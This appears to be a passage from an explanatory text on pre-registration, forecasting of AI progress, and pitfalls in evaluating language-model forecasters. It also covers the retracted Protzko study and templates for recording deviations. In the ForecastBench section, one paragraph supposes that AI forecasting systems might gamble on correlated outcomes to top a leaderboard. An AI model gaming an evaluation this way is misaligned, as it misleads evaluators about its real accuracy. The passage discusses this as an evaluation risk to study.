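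Hofman and colleagues suggest that researchers could save their time-stamped registration forms in the repository that holds their code. This would be enough to keep an honest team to its plan, but to convince anyone else, the team also needs to give an outside party a copy or hash of the file before the runs begin.

*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a language-model study that did this. Its authors lodged the plan with the Open Science Framework at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026, under an embargo, and published the file's fingerprint. Their rule for deviations was harsher than İşcan's, because any recorded deviation would reduce every claim in the study to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred and they applied the rule, so the paper gives no verdict on any of the study's claims. The registry's timestamp shows when the plan arrived but not whether anyone had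 already tried the prompts, so readers still depend on the authors' account of what they knew when they froze the plan.

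## Forecasts of AI progress and tests of AI forecasters

Readers of a language-model experiment usually have to trust that the researchers did not try the prompts before registering the plan. A forecast of an event three years away requires less trust, because nobody can see the outcome before making the forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that produced many such forecasts about AI.

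### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually well in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts, many of them on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline forecasts with the institute, gives 31 October 2022 as the last day for changing forecasts, a month before ChatGPT came out.

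Each of the 172 questions needed resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the outcome. One question asked when a single AI system would first meet four conditions. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The answer to that question depends on one person's judgment, but the criterion makes clear who that person is.

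By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results, taken from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
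| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By the time of the gold medal, people had been watching language models improve for almost three years. Someone who now says the result was obvious may sincerely believe they expected it, just as people misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips. The forecasts recorded in 2022 show that well-informed people, paid to be accurate, thought it very unlikely. Because of that record, the superforecasters cannot claim they always considered it a serious possibility.

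### Scoring the olympiad forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For the gold medal, the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the domain experts (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25. If no AI had reached the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

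Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. Simply counting correct yes-or-no calls doesn't have this property, because a forecaster who believes 51% gets the same credit for reporting 99%.

A score of 0.955 is very poor, but it does not prove that 2.3% was the wrong probability, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Any other forecast allows for both outcomes, so a single outcome can only make us trust one forecaster more than another.

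In 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, also an AI researcher, put it at 16% or more. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* said that if the two started with equal weight, a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight (16/8), and no gold medal should give Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (0.92/0.84). Christiano added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. By the same calculation, the gold medal should multiply the domain experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' by 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7.

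Luck in the choice of problems also affected the result. Google and OpenAI each had a model that solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. If the organisers had picked one more very hard problem, both companies would probably have missed gold and the superforecasters would have had an excellent score.

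### What 38 questions can show

All four AI results surprised both groups, but how much this counts against the superforecasters depends on how closely the forecasters thought the results were linked. If the results were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the separate probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the domain experts, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models improved all four results. If a gold medal guaranteed the other three, the probability of all four would be just the probability of the gold medal, and the evidence would favour the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The actual ratio is somewhere in between, and nobody recorded the forecasters' views on the link in 2022.

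Across all 38 questions, the domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected more progress, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster progress in technology generally.

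Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the results so far don't show whose estimates of that risk to trust.

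Later forecasts make it harder to blame the errors on bad luck. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checks forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd chose which forecasts to review, and they too are correlated, but most of the errors were underestimates, as in 2022.

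More questions with short deadlines would help show whether forecasters learn from their mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. In an earlier series on AI benchmarks, machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

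### How loose wording protects a forecast

Todd's FrontierMath forecast gave a number and a date, so it was clear that it was wrong. In March 2025 Todd also wrote that the leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving", and now says that AI is arguably already there in mathematics. But because of the word "might", this claim would have been just as defensible if AI had stalled.

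Even a gold medal can be hard to define. The prediction market question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, on Manifold, required a medal-winning score on the 2025 problems under human time limits, reported by reliable publications within a month. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which was about the Christiano–Yudkowsky forecasts, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its author later had to correct which years counted and change "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Christiano, who had used more than one wording in the original conversation, asked on Manifold for a version that required the AI to exist before the contest, because otherwise people would have to judge whether its developers had tuned it to the published problems.

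The definition of "AGI" causes much larger differences between forecasts. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although that deadline was 20 years later. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that changed the world about as profoundly. The survey also had more respondents and no reward for accuracy, but the definition probably explains much of the gap. A forecaster who predicts "AGI" without defining it can choose the definition after seeing what AI can do.

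### A testable version of "Minimal AGI"

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. A Brier score requires a single probability, so the 65% has to be the forecast. The deadline is clear, but "Minimal AGI" needs a test. Even a definition such as "able to do the mental tasks that most people can do" would leave open which tasks, how reliably, and who decides.

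The tournament's four conditions offer a starting point, though Legg would have to agree that they capture the idea. A registered version might read:

> Minimal AGI exists if a single AI system completed by 31 December 2027 meets all four of these conditions. At most 18 of 30 judges can tell it from a person after two hours. It answers at least 90% of new questions correctly in each of ten academic fields. It solves at least 90% of new interview-level programming problems. It completes the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play. Legg and a sceptic will jointly choose three referees, who will run any missing tests and announce a yes or no by 31 March 2028. Legg's forecast is 65% and the baseline is 5%. If the answer is no, the predicted event did not happen, and no later system or new definition can change that. To test the 65% itself, Legg will name 19 other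 AI milestones with the same probability and with deadlines before 2029. The claim that Legg's 65% forecasts are reliable fails if eight or fewer of the 20 happen.

The thresholds are illustrative. The baseline comes from the tournament's domain experts. Their 90% range for the date of such a system began in 2029, which leaves about a 5% chance of an earlier one. If the answer is yes, Legg scores 0.12 and the baseline scores 0.90. If it is no, Legg scores 0.42 and the baseline scores 0.003. Only nine domain experts answered, and that was four years ago, so it would be better to ask a new panel the same question before Legg signs.

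If the 20 milestones were independent and each really had a 65% chance, 13 would happen on average, and eight or fewer would happen only 2% of the time. AI milestones are not independent, since one slow year could delay most of them. The plan should therefore spread the milestones over different abilities and dates, and treat the 2% as an underestimate.

### How tests on past questions leak

Language models now make forecasts themselves. Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often run a backtest, in which they ask a model about past events as if they had not yet happened. The model must not have information from after the supposed forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such information can reach the model, besides the test-set leaks that affect all machine learning.

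A model's training data may already contain information about the outcome it is asked to forecast. Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but as a warning to users, not a guarantee. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly described a meeting on 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody later adds news to its standing instructions.

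*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines the same problem in models that read central-bank statements from 2021. A model that appears to infer from them that inflation will rise may instead remember that it did. One check, much like a placebo window, is to give the model only the date and ask what happened next. But a model that always predicts rising inflation would also do well in 2021 without remembering anything, so comparing its score with random guessing can mislead.

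Many forecasting systems also search the web, and date limits on search engines are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the first nine months of that year. One result, labelled as from January, highlighted the prize. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

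The choice of questions can leak the answer even if the model sees no later documents. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not be confirmed in 2025. A model that knows the researcher can already grade the question can therefore infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another had answers that followed from the date in this way. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test.

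Questions written from news reports after the event have a different bias, because newspapers report what happened far more than what didn't. They can also be very specific: one benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on that benchmark by exploiting such patterns.

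Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these leaks raised any published score, but even a low leak rate can affect many questions. AIA Forecaster, a system discussed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks occur independently at that rate, a system that reads 30 results per question will meet at least one leak on 39% of questions. The developers also tested the system on 64 questions about events that had not yet happened, but said these were too few to distinguish it from the market.

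### Benchmarks with no known answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems only on events that have not yet happened. Like the Collaboratory's earthquake programs, the systems have to make their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so no search result or training document can contain the answers. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a computer generates the other half from data such as share prices.

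The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in scores on the institute's own benchmark, ForecastBench, and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

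However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, and the newest systems had answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a comparison with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

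Raw Brier scores are not comparable between forecasters who answered different questions. Someone who always gives the correct long-run frequency will average 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. For market questions, ForecastBench therefore scores the market price from the day the forecasts were due and subtracts that score from the forecaster's. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market.

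Forecasters also receive a market price with each question, usually one that is ten days older. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what someone would score by copying it. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the newer price, which ForecastBench hadn't given them. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, so they may know something the price doesn't reflect, but most of the others would have scored higher by copying it.

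Forecasters can still gamble when a test uses future events. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats one party's victory as certain scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is worse, but the chance of a perfect score is even. If some systems bet on each party, a gambler will always top the leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking. They don't know whether current models gamble in this way.

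The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026), Wilson reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

The p-value for the latest gap was 0.935, so the professionals' lead could easily be chance, but this doesn't show that the two sides are equally good. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the bots could plausibly be about 6 points better or worse than the professionals. That range excludes a deficit close to the 20 points seen in 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine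 the season before.

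## A retracted paper on replicability, and how to record deviations

People who recommend pre-registration predict that findings from registered studies will hold up better when repeated. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, seemed to confirm this. Four American laboratories tested 16 new findings in large, pre-registered studies and then repeated one another's studies, and 86% of the repeats succeeded. The team credited "rigour-enhancing" practices, including pre-registration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper less than a year later, partly because the team had not pre-registered the analysis behind that claim.

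### Sixteen findings and 64 repeats

Each of the four laboratories supplied four findings from its own exploratory pilot studies. It then ran a confirmatory test of each finding with about 1,500 participants, and all four laboratories repeated the test. Effects in the independent repeats were on average 97% as large as in the confirmatory tests, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects, according to the Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working*. The Center runs the Open Science Framework registry, and its executive director, Brian Nosek, was one of the paper's 17 authors.

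Success rates like 86% are unusual. The largest recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), retested 274 published claims and got a significant result in the original direction for 55% of them. But such projects start from published positive results, which are more likely than average to have benefited from chance. Tyner and colleagues point out that we should expect some shrinkage for this reason alone.

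The laboratories repeated all 16 findings, including the three whose confirmatory tests had failed, so nobody had selected the confirmatory results for being large. Malte Elson, who reviewed the paper for the journal, saw no reason to expect smaller effects in the repeats. In his report (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), Elson also called the 81% success rate of the confirmatory tests extraordinarily high and suggested that these researchers were better than most at finding real effects. If so, they might have done nearly as well without registering anything.

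The study was observational and applied the special practices to all 16 findings, so it cannot show what those practices did. A comparison group could have shown their effect, for instance another set of findings that the same laboratories tested without the practices. The lack of one was the first objection Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised in a critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023).

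### What the original plan was for

The project began as a study of the decline effect, the name some researchers gave to a pattern they had noticed, that effects tend to shrink as people go on studying them. Most psychologists would blame selective publication and flexible analysis. In the Center for Open Science's *The decline effect*, Nosek recalls that the four laboratory leaders met in 2013 and designed a study to rule out all such conventional explanations and see whether the decline would go away.

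One of the team had a stranger explanation in mind, that merely collecting or analysing data could make an effect shrink later. Bak-Coleman and Devezer report in the published version of their critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that the original plan was to test this idea. A positive result might have revised the "laws of reality". The effects did not decline, and the retracted paper moved most of that analysis to its supplement and focused its main text on replicability instead.

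This would have been acceptable if the paper had called the replicability analysis exploratory. But it stated that the team had pre-registered all "confirmatory tests, replications and analyses", for both the individual studies and the project as a whole. In *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) followed the paper's link and found an analysis plan from 2018, whose results appeared in the appendix, and another from 2019 for exploratory analyses that the paper didn't include. The code for the main results came about a year after the 2019 plan. In March 2024, writers for Spiegeloog, a student magazine in Amsterdam, searched the files and found a plan for analysing the replications but none for testing the claim that rigorous methods had made them succeed.

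The missing plan matters because "replicability" has many definitions. According to Hullman, Bak-Coleman and Devezer identified three ways the paper's measure differed from earlier ones. It counted any repeat with a significant result in the predicted direction as a success, even if the result was inconsistent with the confirmatory test. It included repeats by the laboratory that made the discovery. It also pooled repeats of the same finding with repeats of different findings.

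Pooling repeats across findings makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Sixteen findings with four repeats each give 64 repeats. If 56 succeed and all 64 are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 77% to 94%. But if a real effect always replicates and a false one never does, the 56 successes come from just 14 real effects out of 16, and the interval runs from about 64% to 97%. The appropriate interval is probably somewhere between these two.

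The choice of definition can matter even more than that. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 methods of judging success to their own replications and got success rates from 29% to 75%. Nobody has shown that Protzko and colleagues picked their measure because it gave a high figure, but there would be no need to ask if they had registered their definition.

### The retraction notice and the authors' reply

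The journal investigated for more than seven months. Hullman, whom the editors recruited as a reviewer late in the process, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The notice lists four concerns: the paper misstated the hypotheses that the project was designed to test; it claimed that unregistered measures and analyses were registered; the team chose outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data"; and the reporting of data and analyses was incomplete.

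Hullman herself objected mainly to the pilot studies. The paper said that the laboratories had to pre-register every pilot, but Hullman found only a handful of registrations, and an early draft had let each laboratory decide whether to pre-register. The paper might show that rigorous methods lead to reliable discoveries if the pilots were rigorous, but otherwise it shows only that some psychologists can pick out effects that survive a large test. Both Elson and a reviewer of an earlier submission had asked for more information about the pilots before publication, so the journal must share the blame.

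The authors' side is harder to report because most of it comes through their critics. By Hullman's account, they attribute the retraction to having wrongly said that a couple of the main analyses were pre-registered. They had a reasonable case that replicability was not an afterthought. As Nosek describes the 2013 meeting, the group included everything they could think of to make findings replicable, and in the peer review file the authors present decline and low replicability as two parts of one problem. But discussing that aim in 2013 did not settle how to measure success, and the authors did not tell readers of the paper about the hypothesis that shaped the project's design. The editors allowed the authors to submit a new paper based on the same data.

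The false statement concerned the analysis that combined the individual studies, which may well have followed their own plans. The retraction therefore does not show that the 16 findings are false or that pre-registration is useless. None of the 17 authors or the two journals' reviewers corrected the statement before publication, though several of them were experts on this problem. Apparently a link to a registry was reassuring enough that nobody compared the registered plan with the paper.

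### How often psychologists depart from their plans

Routine comparisons of plans with papers give similar grounds for suspicion. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every article that earned a "Preregistered" badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans, but the researchers had to set 11 aside, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked something basic, such as a sample size or a statistical analysis.

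Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed the plan throughout and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose, and nine of those articles disclosed none of their studies' deviations.

| Part of the plan | Studies that deviated, out of 27 | Deviations not fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 11 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 17 | 12 |
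| Statistical analysis | 18 | 13 |

Many of the deviations were harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and said so. The changes to exclusion rules are more worrying, because leaving out a few participants whose data don't fit the hypothesis is an easy way to get a significant result. One article handled this well by disclosing that four participants were excluded without a registered reason and reporting that the results were the same with them included.

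These were some of the first registered studies in psychology, and the sample is small. Claesen and colleagues admit that they had not pre-registered their own study, and they changed their scoring scheme during it. But they gave authors the benefit of the doubt wherever they could reconcile the plan with the paper, and let them comment on the scores.

Van den Akker and colleagues (2023) compared 459 registered psychology studies with the resulting articles. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* reports that more than half of the articles had dropped or added hypotheses. Van den Akker and colleagues did not find good evidence that the added hypotheses were more likely to be significant, although the changes resemble the outcome switching found in medical trials. Carelessness, or a reviewer's request for a shorter paper, could explain many of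 them.

The same article reports a survey of 34 editors of psychology journals, who said they compared a manuscript with its plan about 65% of the time. Of these editors, 35% said their journal had no formal way of doing so. Only a fifth of the editors who received the survey completed it properly, and those who did are probably more interested in the subject than most.

*Psychological Science* has since abolished its pre-registration badge, after awarding 296 of them by the end of 2022. A study could earn one no matter how vague its plan was. Authors must now state which parts of each study they registered and whether they departed from the plan. The editor, Simine Vazire, also wants reviewers to look just as hard for flexible analysis in unregistered studies, so that researchers who register a plan don't face criticism that everyone else escapes.

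### Whether registration changes results

If registration limits the search for significant results, registered studies should report fewer of them. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) tested this by comparing ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the results exist. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

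Some of that gap has causes other than bias. Many of the registered reports tried to repeat earlier studies, often by people who doubted them. But among the 30 that tested something new, the rate was only 50%. Researchers may also choose this format for risky hypotheses, because the journal will publish whatever they find. No study has assigned researchers to the format at random, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Still, ordinary papers could hardly reach 96% without much selection, since studies with 80% power miss one real effect in five on average, even if every hypothesis is correct.

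There is much less evidence that registration alone helps. In 2024 van den Akker and another group of colleagues compared 193 registered psychology studies, most of which had earned a badge or prize for being registered, with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples and were more likely to include a calculation of statistical power, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Similarly, Brodeur and colleagues found that registration in economics made no visible difference without a detailed plan.

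The contrast suggests that the effect of pre-registration depends on whether anybody enforces the plan. Reviewers of a registered report have read the plan and will notice if the endpoint changes, but an author with only a registry entry can usually expect nobody to check it.

### When a deviation is justified

Keeping to the plan is sometimes the worse choice. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), distinguishes five situations in which researchers may need to depart from it. All of them could arise in a test of the farmer whose aching knee is supposed to predict rain:

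- An unforeseen event: the weather station closes halfway through the season.
- An error in the plan: it requires a metre of rain instead of a millimetre.
- Missing information: it does not say how to count two aches on the same day.
- A violated assumption that nobody had tested: the statistical test treats the days as independent, but the wet days come in long runs.
- A false auxiliary hypothesis: the plan relies on the farmer's text messages arriving at once, and it turns out that a weak signal delayed some of them until after the rain had begun.

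Lakens judges a deviation by how it affects the test's severity (how likely the test was to expose a false claim) and the validity of the conclusion. A deviation can affect the two differently. If the researcher extends the 24-hour limit to 30 hours after seeing a shower arrive at hour 27, severity falls, because a knee that can't predict rain is now more likely to pass. If the researcher notices that wet days cluster and replaces a flat 40% chance of rain with shifted calendars, severity will usually rise, because a knee that merely aches in wet spells will no longer pass. Correcting the metre to a millimetre mainly improves validity, since no knee could have passed the test as written and a failure would have meant nothing.

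Sticking to a plan can greatly increase the risk of a false positive, as a common statistical example shows. Suppose a plan specifies Student's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes that the two groups vary equally, but the group of 20 turns out to have twice the standard deviation of the group of 80. The test then understates the uncertainty by about a third, and if there is no real difference between the groups, it gives a false positive about 18% of the time instead of 5%. Welch's version of the test doesn't assume equal variation and stays near 5%, so a researcher who switches to it makes the result more trustworthy by departing from the plan.

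### Rubin's objection

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that this tolerance defeats the purpose of preregistration. Mayo's idea of severity rests on a kind of statistics in which an error rate describes what a procedure would do over many repetitions with new data. A researcher willing to change the plan for good reasons would meet different problems in different samples, and so would not always use the same test. Rubin therefore applies the formula for the toxicologist's many tests, 1 − 0.95^k, where k is the number of tests the researcher might use. A fixed plan has a known k, but nobody can list all the surprises that might have justified changing an adjustable one, so its k and error rate are unknown. Rubin concludes that readers are then no better placed than they would be without a plan, even if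 no surprise occurred in this study.

He adds that most researchers treat their plans as adjustable. Leading advocates call pre-registration "a plan, not a prison", and in the surveys he collects, an average of about three-quarters of registered studies deviate from their plans.

Lakens's article appeared before Rubin's, so it answers the objection only indirectly. Lakens proposes that other researchers judge a deviation by asking what else the authors could plausibly have done and what results those alternatives would have given. Rubin replies that this examines the sample that was drawn, whereas the error rate depends on all the samples that could have been drawn.

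The formula, however, describes someone who runs all k tests and reports whichever succeeds. A researcher who runs a single test, chosen according to some feature of the data, has an error rate of

w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + … + wₖαₖ

where each w is the share of samples that lead to a given test and each α is how often that test falsely succeeds in those samples. Suppose the groups vary equally in 70% of samples, which get Student's test, and unequally in 30%, which get Welch's. If each test falsely succeeds in 5% of the samples that lead to it, the overall rate is also 5%. Rubin's formula would give 9.75%.

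The error rate rises when whatever prompts the change is related to the result, as it was for the researcher who tested a useless vitamin on whichever sex showed the larger difference. How much two groups vary is usually only weakly related to which average will be higher, so switching to Welch's test raises the error rate only slightly. Excluding participants who "didn't take the task seriously", after seeing their scores, could raise it a lot. Rubin is therefore right that allowing any well-meant change leaves the error rate uncertain, but the uncertainty is much greater for some changes than for others, and a reader needs the original plan to tell which kind occurred.

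Researchers can also remove some of the uncertainty by planning for likely surprises, as the Pre-SPEC framework recommends. A rule such as "use Welch's test in all cases" has almost no downside.

Rubin has a second argument, which applies even to plans that nobody changes. Karl Popper, whom supporters of pre-registration often cite, defined severity differently from Mayo:

severity = P(e | h, b) / P(e | b)

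where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge that everyone accepts for the moment. A test is severe if the hypothesis makes the result much more probable than it would otherwise be. As with Bayes' theorem and the date of a prediction, no term in the formula stands for what the researcher planned or how many other tests they ran. Popper expected scientists to be biased and relied on their rivals to attack the result.

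That works well if rivals can repeat the study cheaply and want to, but badly for an earthquake forecast that takes thirty years to test. It is also hard to decide what e is. If the evidence is that workers exposed to a chemical have significantly more skin cancer, its probability without the hypothesis is at most 5%. If the evidence is that a toxicologist who tested for twenty diseases found a significant difference in one of them, the probability is 64%. Critics can't choose the second description unless they know about the other nineteen tests.

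Rubin argues more persuasively that registering a method may make researchers feel bound to it and ignore a better one. One student in Hofman and colleagues' sessions did this when filling in missing values. A good way of recording deviations makes this less likely because it gives researchers an acceptable way to change their minds.

### A template for deviations

Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton designed a table for recording deviations, which *Psychological Science* now strongly encourages authors to use. Each deviation gets its own row. Authors pick its type from a list (such as a change to the sample size or the exclusion rules), then its reason and timing. They copy the plan's original wording, describe what they did instead, and explain how the change may affect a reader's view of the results.

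The timing of a deviation has five possible values: before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone had access to the data, after access but before the planned result was known, and after the planned result was known. These are more informative than the usual "before" or "after" because a team may have had the data for months without running the main analysis. Readers still have to take the team's word for the timing unless a dated message or an access log supports it.

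A separate part of the table lists unregistered steps, which are decisions that the plan should have covered but didn't. For example, a plan might say that the analysis will adjust for parents' education without saying how to combine the mother's with the father's. The researchers then have to choose a method, and no choice would contradict the plan. Willroth and Atherton also recommend reporting the planned analysis next to the changed one wherever possible. The Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* offers a similar template as an online form, which produces a document that researchers can archive and link to the original plan.

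In an invented example, a team claims it can predict rockfalls on a cliff above a road. It announces ten 24-hour windows, and a vibration sensor on the cliff records whether any rock falls. Rock falls in 25% of comparison windows of the same length, chosen at random from the same season. The sensor's memory card then fails during two of the ten windows. The example entry for this deviation adds rows for both results to the items in Willroth and Atherton's table.

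| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "A window succeeds if the sensor records a rockfall and fails otherwise. The claim fails unless the probability of at least this many successes in ten windows, at 25% each, is below 0.05." |
| Change | The team left out windows 4 and 9 and applied the same test to the other eight. |
| Type | Exclusion of data |
| Reason | Unforeseen event. The memory card failed, so the sensor recorded nothing in either window. The plan did not mention equipment failure. |
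| Timing | 2 April, after data collection and before anyone had opened the rockfall record. The team emailed the decision to the registry that day. The technician who replaced the card had seen only the hours of operation. |
| Result under the plan | 5 successes in 10 windows, p = 0.078. The claim fails. |
| Result after the change | 5 successes in 8 windows, p = 0.027. The claim passes. |
| Likely effect on the conclusion | Large, and in favour of the claim. With a rockfall in either lost window, the full count would have been at least 6 in 10 (p = 0.020 or less) and the claim would have passed. With none, it would have failed. The team therefore reports the test as unresolved. |

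The deviation is reasonable and well timed. A broken sensor does not show that no rock fell, so counting the lost windows as failures would be an error. But the two analyses disagree, and reporting only the second would hide how much the result depends on two windows that nobody observed.

The change also affects how severe the test was. The table compares a method that does no better than chance with one that is right 60% of the time.

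| Rule | Useless method passes | Method that is right 60% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten working windows, at least 6 successes needed | 2.0% | 63% |
| Two lost windows count as failures, at least 6 successes needed | 0.4% | 32% |
| Two lost windows left out, at least 5 successes needed | 2.7% | 59% |

Leaving out the lost windows makes a false success slightly more likely than in the original design, but still less likely than the 5% the plan allowed. Keeping them would halve the chance of recognising a good method. Even a team that waited to see the results before choosing between the last two rules could not raise the false-success rate above 2.7%, because any result that passes the stricter rule also passes the other one. Rubin's unknown inflation therefore has a known limit here, but only for this choice. The true rate would be higher if the team would also have been willing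 to lengthen the windows or count a rockfall on the next cliff.

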